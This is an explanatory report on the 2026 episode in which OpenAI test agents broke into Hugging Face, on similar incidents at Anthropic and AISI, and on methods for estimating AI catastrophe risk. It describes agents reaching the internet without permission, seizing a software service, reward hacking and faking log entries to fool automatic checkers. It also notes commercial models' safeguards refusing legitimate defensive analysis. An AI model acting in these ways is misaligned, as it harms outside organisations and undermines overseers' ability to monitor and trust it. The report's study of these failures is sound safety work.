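According to Hugging Face, AI also helped with the defence. An AI system that looks for unusual activity alerted the company, and other AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. The company first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, instead.

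### An ordinary failure, or what people had predicted?

Some people see the attack as a familiar failure of security and supervision. The Breakthrough Journal points out that the agents used methods human hackers have relied on for decades, and that OpenAI had run them without its usual safeguards and given them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. On this view, the agents did what their training had rewarded, which doesn't require a will of their own.

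OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the same test, but they decided not to stop the test. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over the service that supplied them with software. Staff replaced the service, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames the company's monitoring and governance.

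Others think the agents behaved as researchers had been predicting for years. The agents acquired access and resources without permission, much as in the second step of the argument for loss of control that Swoboda and colleagues set out. OpenAI accepts that the agents were misaligned but calls the case an outlier.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training, in which a model receives a reward for completing tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. This is the same problem as in the boat race, but with a far more capable agent. OpenAI found that both this kind of cheating and probing of the surrounding computers became more frequent over the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

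The two readings account for different facts:

| Fact | Failure of security and supervision | Capable systems acting outside instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw warnings and let the tests continue | Explains it | Does not explain it |
| Agents could reach the internet from a closed environment | Explains why the barriers were weak | Explains why agents tested them |
| Agents used flaws that nobody had known about | Explains it only in part, since nobody can repair an unknown flaw | Explains it |
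| Agents broke a rule that their own reasoning acknowledged | Does not explain it | Explains it |
| Agents meant to work alone formed a large organisation | Explains the opportunity | Explains it in part, though OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in other settings |
| Agents damaged their own runs to help others | Does not explain it | Does not fit the prediction that systems protect themselves |
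| Break-ins became far rarer with OpenAI's normal instructions | Explains it | Shows that the tendency depends on the setting |

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. This is hard to reconcile with the standard prediction that an AI will try to keep itself running. It is still worrying, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves can do things that a group of cautious individuals can't. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent did not recognise that anyone was correcting it. It attributed the failure to maintenance or heavy use and waited for the service to recover, rather than resisting correction, which is what people who fear loss of control expect a system to do.

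The investigators also found evidence of concealment. At least a fifth of the agents whose records they examined had shown interest in falsifying those records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained small faked entries that looked like trials of a technique. In their reasoning, the agents always described the target as the automatic checker, never people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but a company that relies on an agent's records to supervise it needs to know which records the agent can change.

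The records behind these findings were so long that the investigators had to let GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators say that it was often unreliable and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their account, but they report that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

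The Breakthrough Journal argues that the notion of misalignment is incoherent, because people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a biological weapon and when it ignores an instruction not to hack a website. It adds that people disagree about what they want from AI. This is a fair objection to the slogan that AI should share human values, but it does not affect the Hugging Face case, because the agents broke an explicit rule, and we can recognize that without agreeing on what humanity wants.

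The July 2026 incident can be explained as both a security failure and an AI safety failure. Better barriers and quicker supervision would have kept the agents from harming anyone outside OpenAI, and even behind poor barriers the agents would have done no harm if they had followed their instructions. Nothing in the incident suggests that the agents wanted power or hated anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But people who fear loss of control have mostly argued that AI could do harm without hatred, and here pursuing a test score was enough to lead the agents to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test.

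### Did it all happen in laboratories?

Other agents reached systems outside their tests in 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that testers had set up wrongly. Some of the tests took place as early as April. In one case, a harmful software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. OpenAI said in September that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

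AISI, which specialises in testing AI safely, also had an incident. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Three organisations had much the same kind of accident in one year, which makes it harder to blame careless staff at OpenAI alone.

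Mueller wrote in December 2025 that such behaviour had not appeared outside laboratories. That was a reasonable description of the public record at the time, because although the espionage campaign had reached real victims, people directed it. By the following summer his claim was partly out of date, because agents had entered the systems of companies that had never agreed to a test. It still holds in the narrower sense that all these agents started out in tests and none was a product doing a customer's work.

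The incident counts more strongly against Mueller's assurance that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong. OpenAI did that on July 5 and 6, when it blocked the known flaws and erased the messages. Agents had a new message board within two days of the restart, and a new route to the internet. OpenAI later shut down the whole family of models and locked the main one away, which worked. So people could fix the problem, but the first fix failed because it closed particular routes without changing the behaviour that had led agents to find them.

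In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal made the related claim that every high-profile incident had occurred in a setting designed to test the limits of models. It compared these tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to extremes. The claim is largely right about the break-ins that made the news. But engineers choose where to fly a prototype so that a crash won't hurt anyone on the ground. By that standard, a test has failed if the model breaks into a stranger's computers.

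The claim also leaves out that the behaviour arose during ordinary work. On May 8 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to break through to them and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database for a similar task and left a note asking other agents to upload it. These were office and research tasks, unrelated to hacking or to testing anyone's limits. They happened to be impossible, as tasks outside laboratories sometimes are. The episodes did no known harm, and nobody outside OpenAI heard of them until August, so they don't strictly refute a claim about high-profile incidents, but they make it less reassuring.

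The Journal's claim that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards is better supported. After the attack, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that break-ins could become more than a hundred times rarer. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose products are at issue, but they suggest that the danger depends heavily on how people deploy a model.

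A hundredfold reduction may still leave many break-ins. Suppose one run in 50 would end in a break-in if there were no safeguards. With safeguards it would be one in 5,000, and a company that gave agents a million such tasks would have 200 break-ins. Most customers' tasks give agents less reason to break in than ExploitGym does, so the real number should be far lower, but nobody has published it.

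### Money, data and lives

The harm from agents acting on their own has been small so far, and nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of the incidents. The harm at Hugging Face consisted of stolen credentials, four private collections of code, some private data and a lot of repair work. OpenAI found no sign that the agents' changes reached Hugging Face's public software. None of the companies appears to have published a total cost, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that their analysis alone used about $400,000 worth of computing.

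People who use AI to attack others have probably done more damage. The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had all recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, which did not come from tests. Engadget reported that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, had been down for days. It is not yet clear how much AI contributed to these attacks, and "AI-assisted" can mean anything from writing an email to running the whole operation.

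NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, stopped work at ports, factories and hospitals around the world. It was probably the most expensive cyberattack in history. The American government estimated the damage at about $10 billion, roughly what the world economy produced in an hour. Even that was well short of a global catastrophe, and no incident involving AI agents has come close to NotPetya, let alone to the takeover of much of the internet that Amodei considers possible.

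The agents' goals, as well as their abilities, limited the damage they did. They had administrator-level access to parts of a company on which much of the AI industry relies, and they used it to look for clues about a test. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done much more harm with the same access. NotPetya's makers did want to destroy data, and their program spread by itself even though it could not plan. OpenAI expects criminals and states to copy the way the agents worked together and use it deliberately.

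To kill on a large scale, a cyberattack would have to keep electricity, water or hospitals out of action across a wide area for weeks, while engineers tried to run them by hand. The closest measured result is Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a small simulated plant with nobody defending it. Real plants differ from one another, and many still have manual controls and staff who know how to use them. An attacker would have to overcome those obstacles again at each site, unless many sites shared the same equipment and the same flaw.

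## How the probability and size of AI harm are estimated

AI agents acting on their own have done little harm so far. How reassuring that is depends on the chance of a much larger harm. People estimate that chance by counting past harm, running controlled tests, building models that link several steps together, or asking well-informed people to forecast. Each method in this list relies less on observation than the one before it, and only models and forecasts can address extinction.

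### Four years without a catastrophe

Counting past cases is a good way to estimate a harm that is common and whose causes change slowly. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, and assuming a similar total for next year gives a fairly good forecast.

Counts of AI harm are less useful for estimating its probability. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, has more than a thousand entries, but nobody knows what share of AI uses went badly. A rise in entries could mean that AI does more harm, that more people use it, or that more journalists write about it.

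It can also be hard to tell whether AI played any part in an incident. In November 2026 computer failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. America's homeland security secretary said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though he himself was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the causes that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan and insufficient network capacity at Microsoft.

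For catastrophes the count is zero. ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in November 2022, and in the four years since then AI has not caused one. Suppose catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of getting through T years without one is

e^(−λT)

The usual 95 per cent bound is the rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. For four years,

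e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ = (ln 20) / 4 ≈ 0.75

The record is therefore compatible with a rate as high as three catastrophes every four years. Hardly anyone thinks the rate is that high, but for reasons other than the record. It would take 300 years without a catastrophe to lower the upper bound to one a century.

Concorde showed that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. It flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but by July 2000 the whole fleet had made only about 90,000 flights, roughly as many as Boeing 737s made in a week. The same formula, with flights in place of years, gives an upper bound of 33 fatal accidents per million flights. That month a Concorde crashed outside Paris, killing 113 people. This one accident brought Concorde's rate to 11 per million flights, several times the rate for most other airliners.

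The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months. If the rate were λ in the first year and doubled each year, the expected number of catastrophes over the four years would be λ + 2λ + 4λ + 8λ = 15λ, and the absence of any catastrophe would limit λ to 0.2. The rate in the fifth year would be 16λ, so the upper bound for the coming year would be 3.2 catastrophes instead of 0.75.

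Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes occur by counting small ones, because the same process causes both and each step up in magnitude makes an earthquake about ten times rarer. Small and large AI harms, such as a stolen password and a man-made pandemic, have much less in common, so the frequency of one is weak evidence of the frequency of the other. People also can't estimate the risk of human extinction from how often it has happened, because anyone alive to check would find no past extinctions, however great the danger had been.

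### What a test measures

Controlled tests can reveal a danger before it has hurt anyone. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in all 12 attempts. A model with success rate p succeeds 12 times in a row with probability p¹², which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.78. The model's success rate against that network, under those conditions, is therefore very probably above 78 per cent. These 12 attempts provide more information about this one ability than four years without a catastrophe provide about the risk of one.

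Rare failures need much larger tests. To show with the same confidence that an agent breaks its rules in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a single violation. Computers can complete that many runs, but the result applies to real use only if the runs resemble it. Laboratory studies with people are much harder to run at that scale. Hong and colleagues' study of 153 novices was too small to determine whether AI had doubled their chances of success.

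A test gives the chance that an attempt to cause harm will succeed, which is only one part of the risk. Nobody can test an actual pandemic or power grid collapse, so estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires combining test results with numbers from other sources.

### Multiplying the steps

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong, their probabilities multiply. If any one of them is enough, the probabilities roughly add, provided they are small. Suppose a basement floods when the river rises (1 chance in 100 each year) and the floodgate fails (1 in 50), or when a pipe bursts (1 in 1,000). The yearly chance of a flood is then about

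(0.01 × 0.02) + 0.001 = 0.0012

Most of the risk comes from the pipe, which the owner might not have guessed.

Luuk lists six conditions that must all hold for an AI catastrophe to unfold within days or weeks. A superintelligent agent must exist. It must have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, and must quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous. The knowledge and control must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the agent or somebody else must promptly misuse them. Luuk doesn't assign probabilities to these conditions, but people can use them to find where they disagree, such as whether slow experiments would delay the agent's learning or whether locks and permissions would stop it from turning knowledge into control.

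The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did attach numbers in 2021, in a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier statements are true:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build capable AI agents that plan | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
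| Some unsafe ones will seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers of the report also gave their own probabilities, and one reviewer's product was below one in a million while another's was above three in four.

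Modest differences in the estimate for each step can produce such a spread. Six steps at 60 per cent each multiply to under 5 per cent, while six at 80 per cent give 26 per cent, and few people can say whether 60 or 80 per cent better fits their belief about a single step. Yudkowsky objects that an author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because people hesitate to call any stage nearly certain. Another mistake is to leave out a route to harm, as Carlsmith's chain does with misuse by terrorists.

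Steps may also fail together. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. An analyst who had treated the generator failures as independent would have thought this practically impossible.

Even the best-known fault trees seem more useful for identifying how a system might fail than for estimating how likely it is to fail. In 1975 a study for America's nuclear regulator put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 for each year that a reactor runs. Four years later, part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. American power reactors had by then run for a total of only about 500 reactor-years, so the study's figure implied a chance of about 2.5 per cent that a meltdown would have happened. The accident could have been bad luck, or the estimate could have been too low. But the study had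 correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and both contributed to the accident.

### An example with invented numbers

How much does the choice of method matter? Every number about AI in this example is invented. Suppose that two groups a year attempt a biological attack, that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that a success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are the number of attempts times the chance of success times the deaths per success:

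2 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 200 a year

Suppose AI raises the chance of success to 3 per cent. Expected deaths rise to 600 a year, so AI adds 400. These figures are averages over many years. In about 94 years out of 100, neither attempt would succeed and nobody would die.

Now add a remote possibility. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI helps to cause a disaster that kills 100 million people:

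0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 a year

The unlikely disaster now accounts for about 94 per cent of the 10,600 expected deaths. Road crashes still kill over a hundred times that many people, so a government that ranked dangers by expected deaths would address road safety first.

That ranking depends almost entirely on the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If the chance is 1 in a million, the disaster adds an average of only 100 deaths a year, fewer than the ordinary attacks. If it is 1.2 per cent a year, the disaster adds about as many deaths as road accidents. A large enough trial could measure the change from 1 to 3 per cent, at least roughly, but no trial can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million for an event that has never happened.

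### Asking people

That number usually comes from asking people. Two organisations have done the most to collect such estimates about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make better predictions, and AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. The surveys differ in whom they asked, when, and about what:

| Survey | When | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
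|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Same | Same | AI experts | Same | 3% |
| Follow-up on the disagreement | 2023 | 11 sceptics | AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Same | Same | 11 worried people | Same | 20% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
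| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI researchers | Same | 10% |
| Poll before a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 | 25% |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament with 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were specialists in particular dangers. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. After months of argument, the AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, was still about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period at about 2 per cent, and the experts put it at about 12 per cent.

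The forecasters' track records do not settle whose estimate of extinction risk is better. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how fast AI would improve. The typical superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk less. However, the institute found hardly any relation between participants' accuracy on the questions it could already score and their estimates of extinction risk.

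In the follow-up study, the institute brought 11 sceptics and 11 worried people together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. Neither group changed its views much. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

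The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. So they disagreed partly about timing. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought large changes usually come slowly and demanded strong evidence for an exception, while the worried group thought machines more capable than people would be an exception.

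AI Impacts asks about more than extinction, since people could lose power permanently and still be alive. Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes the latest survey, whose answers AI Impacts published in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave them at least a 25 per cent chance. The mean of about 18 per cent is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers.

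Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the question's framing in an earlier round of AI Impacts' survey encouraged extreme answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that differently worded questions produced similar results, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023, and that 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the last page. That completion rate means few respondents gave up partway, but it doesn't show how the nine in ten people who never replied would have answered.

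Wording clearly affected answers elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098.

A researcher can also assign extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry little about it. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. In AI Impacts' sample, 83 per cent thought AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

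Attendees of the 2026 summit gave the highest median in the table, but people who go to such a meeting are already worried. Similar selection affects the interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI laboratories that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published in 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind said the risk of extinction was at least 10 per cent.

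Large language models produce estimates similar to those of researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10 per cent when 241 models from 33 developers were asked the AI Impacts question. The middle 90 per cent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models were trained on much the same text, including discussions of these surveys.

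### A panel on catastrophe by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of the largest panel of 2026, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks by the Delphi method. In this method, people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results between late 2025 and late 2030, a period that ends soon enough for the forecasts to be checked.

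Those results need not involve any deaths. The alternatives in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths would equal $100 billion in losses only if each life were valued at $100,000, far below the roughly $13 million that American transport officials use. The study acknowledges that its levels might not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

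There is a quick way to check such answers for consistency. If 18 independent dangers each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The figures actually imply a lower total, because one disaster could count under several headings. Anyone who quotes the individual figures should still be ready to say what total they believe. The panel thought affordable countermeasures would reduce every risk, but that five, including weapons and cyberattacks, would remain above 10 per cent.

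### Is p(doom) worth having?

The technology newsletter Big Technology argues that the risk of AI killing everyone is "completely unquantifiable" and that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

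The usual reply is that people who have to make a decision rely on some number, whether they state it or not. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. It is worth buying if

p × L > C, which means p > C / L

A $1 billion safeguard that would prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 1,000. A government that refuses to pay for it is acting as if the probability were lower than that. A government does not need to know whether the probability is 3 or 10 per cent to make this decision, since both are far above 1 in 1,000.

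This argument is a good defence of rough numbers, but not of precise ones. When honest estimates range from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a safeguard that is worth its cost across the whole range is easy to justify, but the case for one that is worth its cost only above 10 per cent depends on whose estimate the government prefers. The formula also assumes that the safeguard works, which may be just as uncertain. The Breakthrough Journal recommends examining specific pathways to disaster instead, because evidence about those can improve from year to year. But someone who has examined a pathway still has to decide whether to spend money on blocking it.

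### When extinction enters the sum

Homeland Security Newswire's objection that extinction makes almost any sacrifice look tolerable is easy to illustrate. At $13 million a life, the 8.2 billion people alive are worth about $107 quadrillion. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then justify spending

0.000001 × $107 quadrillion ≈ $107 billion

Nobody could detect a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an event that has never happened, so almost any project could claim to have achieved it. Estimates of the harm are many times larger when they also count the generations who would never be born.

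The calculation has at least two flaws. First, officials derive the $13 million from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and paying that rate for everyone would take nearly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Second, a halt to AI research might reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, but it might raise it by as much if it delayed a vaccine against a future plague, so the argument supports neither halting research nor continuing it.

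The article proposes examining capability, likelihood and consequence separately before combining them, as physicists did when they asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. This is sound advice for very small probabilities that no reasons support, but it doesn't answer someone who has reasons for putting the risk at 10 per cent. Extinction would then dominate the calculation because of its substantial probability as well as its severity, so a critic has to dispute the reasons for the estimate.

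### How safe is safe enough?

Industries that can kill many people at once have had to decide how much risk to accept. Aircraft regulators based their modern standard on the accident record. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flying hours. About a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that about a hundred different failures could destroy an airliner, so they divided that rate by a hundred and required each such failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours.

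No manufacturer can test a part for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years, so engineers test components for shorter periods and combine the results in fault trees. They also have to classify the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in its MCAS software within seconds, so it did not class such a fault as catastrophic in normal flight, and the software did not have to meet the strictest standard.

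The US nuclear regulator's goal is that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death its neighbours already face. Its working target is less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. If all of the world's roughly 440 power reactors only just met that target, a core would be damaged about every 23 years.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, several countries use a frequency-consequence curve, an idea that the British nuclear engineer Reginald Farmer proposed in 1967. The curve sets the highest acceptable yearly frequency for accidents that kill at least N people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the curve through that point is

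F = 0.01 / N

so an accident that killed at least 500 people would have to be rarer than 1 in 50,000 a year. The Netherlands has used a steeper curve, F = 0.001 / N², which allows an accident ten times as deadly only if it is a hundred times as rare.

Forecasts of AI risk can far exceed these standards. The Health and Safety Executive's upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from an industrial activity. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is about 1 per cent a year for every person on Earth, a hundred times the limit. The British curve would allow an accident with a million deaths once in 100 million years. IDM says that many frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over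 five years "intolerable", though *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses 10 per cent only to compare risks, not as a threshold.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because its two sides rely on different methods. Regulators apply their limits to one plant or one type of aircraft, using measured failure rates for valves, pumps and sensors, whereas the figures for AI are opinions about a whole technology. Certifying a model in the same way would require a list of its possible failures, a measured rate for each, and a unit of use comparable to the flying hour. It would also require a design that stayed the same long enough to test, and some way to allow for attackers who look for whatever the tests missed. Developers have begun to measure some failure rates (OpenAI, for example, measured a hundredfold reduction in break-ins), but no regulator has set a rate that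 a model must achieve.

### What California and New York call catastrophic

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful AI models, sets a threshold for the severity of a catastrophe but no numerical threshold for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

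New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that text with wording close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main difference from California's law is that developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California normally allows.

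Both laws set the threshold for a catastrophe far below what most people mean by the word. The Lion Air crash killed more than three times as many people as California's threshold of 50, and the NotPetya cyberattack cost ten times the state's threshold of $1 billion. The two thresholds are consistent with each other, since $1 billion for 50 people is $20 million per person, not far from the $13 million that American officials use to value a death.

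Neither law sets a numerical probability above which a risk counts as material. The laws require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to follow what they publish, so each company in effect chooses its own level of tolerable risk, which an airline could not do. The low threshold for harm does make risk easier to estimate, because incidents that kill 50 people are common enough in other industries to learn from, while there are no past human extinctions to study.

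### Could agents take over the internet by September 2027?

These methods can be applied to a specific warning that Amodei gave on September 12, 2026. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He reasoned from the attack on Hugging Face, where he thought a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*).

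That is a claim about ability. For the damage to follow, all of these would have to be true:

1. Agents can break into a large share of the internet's very different systems.
2. They do so against instructions, or somebody orders them to.
3. Nobody cuts off their computing power in time.
4. They keep control while defenders repair and disconnect machines.
5. The losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

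The first condition has few precedents. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Twenty years later the Conficker worm infected several million, a much smaller share of the internet. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says that seizing the whole internet would be nearly impossible even for AI agents, because it is made up of so many separate networks and technologies.

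An attacker might not need to reach the whole internet, because agents could do global damage through a few widely used software suppliers, as Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel pointed out in the same article. In July 2024, a faulty update from one such supplier, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, and grounded flights around the world. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had already targeted this kind of supplier in May 2026. The target was RubyGems, a site from which programmers download shared code, and researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there.

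On the second condition, there is strong evidence that agents sometimes attack strangers without permission. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had also used a little-used German programmers' wiki as a message board, leaving about 18,000 posts. But Sabin notes that the Hugging Face agents lacked some of their usual safeguards. A human attacker could also order an agent to attack, and criminals whom Claude's safeguards had blocked were already moving to open models.

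The experts' most useful disagreement is about the third condition. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on hijacked machines. Agents need a large model and the chips to run it, and a hijacked camera or router could not run a frontier model. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this requirement "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that hosts the model can cut the agents off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for computing.

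AI agents may be harder to contain than Lee suggests. They could use their expensive computing to find flaws and write a worm, which would then spread as ordinary software, as NotPetya did. The developer would also have to notice in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

There is very little public evidence on the last two conditions. Hugging Face shut the intruders out within days, and no one has yet tested whether agents can keep control of millions of machines while thousands of organisations try to remove them. A loss of $200 billion would be 20 times the loss from NotPetya. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the scenario far-fetched and says anyone can invent such plots without showing how to get "from the concept to reality".

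Amodei may have better grounds than he has published, since he can see models that outsiders can't, but his public evidence is one incident and a trend. The trend continued three months after his essay, when GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's hardened network. That result makes the first condition more credible for any single company, but it is much weaker evidence that agents could control most of the internet at once. A narrower warning, that attackers could cause tens of billions of dollars in damage through one popular supplier, would depend on far fewer steps succeeding.

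The twelve months end in September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, Amodei can still say that a swarm could have done it, and if a large botnet has appeared, his critics can say that it was not the entire internet. For anyone to score the forecast, he would have to state how many machines the agents must be able to control, for how long, and who would judge this.

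## The case that concern about AI safety is overstated

Amodei's critics called his botnet warning far-fetched, meaning that they thought it was unlikely to come true. People can overstate a danger in other ways too. Suppose a village council wants to move everyone out because the old dam above the village may burst. One villager thinks the dam is much stronger than the council believes. Another expects a burst would flood some cellars but drown nobody. A third accepts the estimates but complains that the council discusses the dam at every meeting while lorries speed past the school. A fourth objects only to moving out, because a new overflow channel would be enough.

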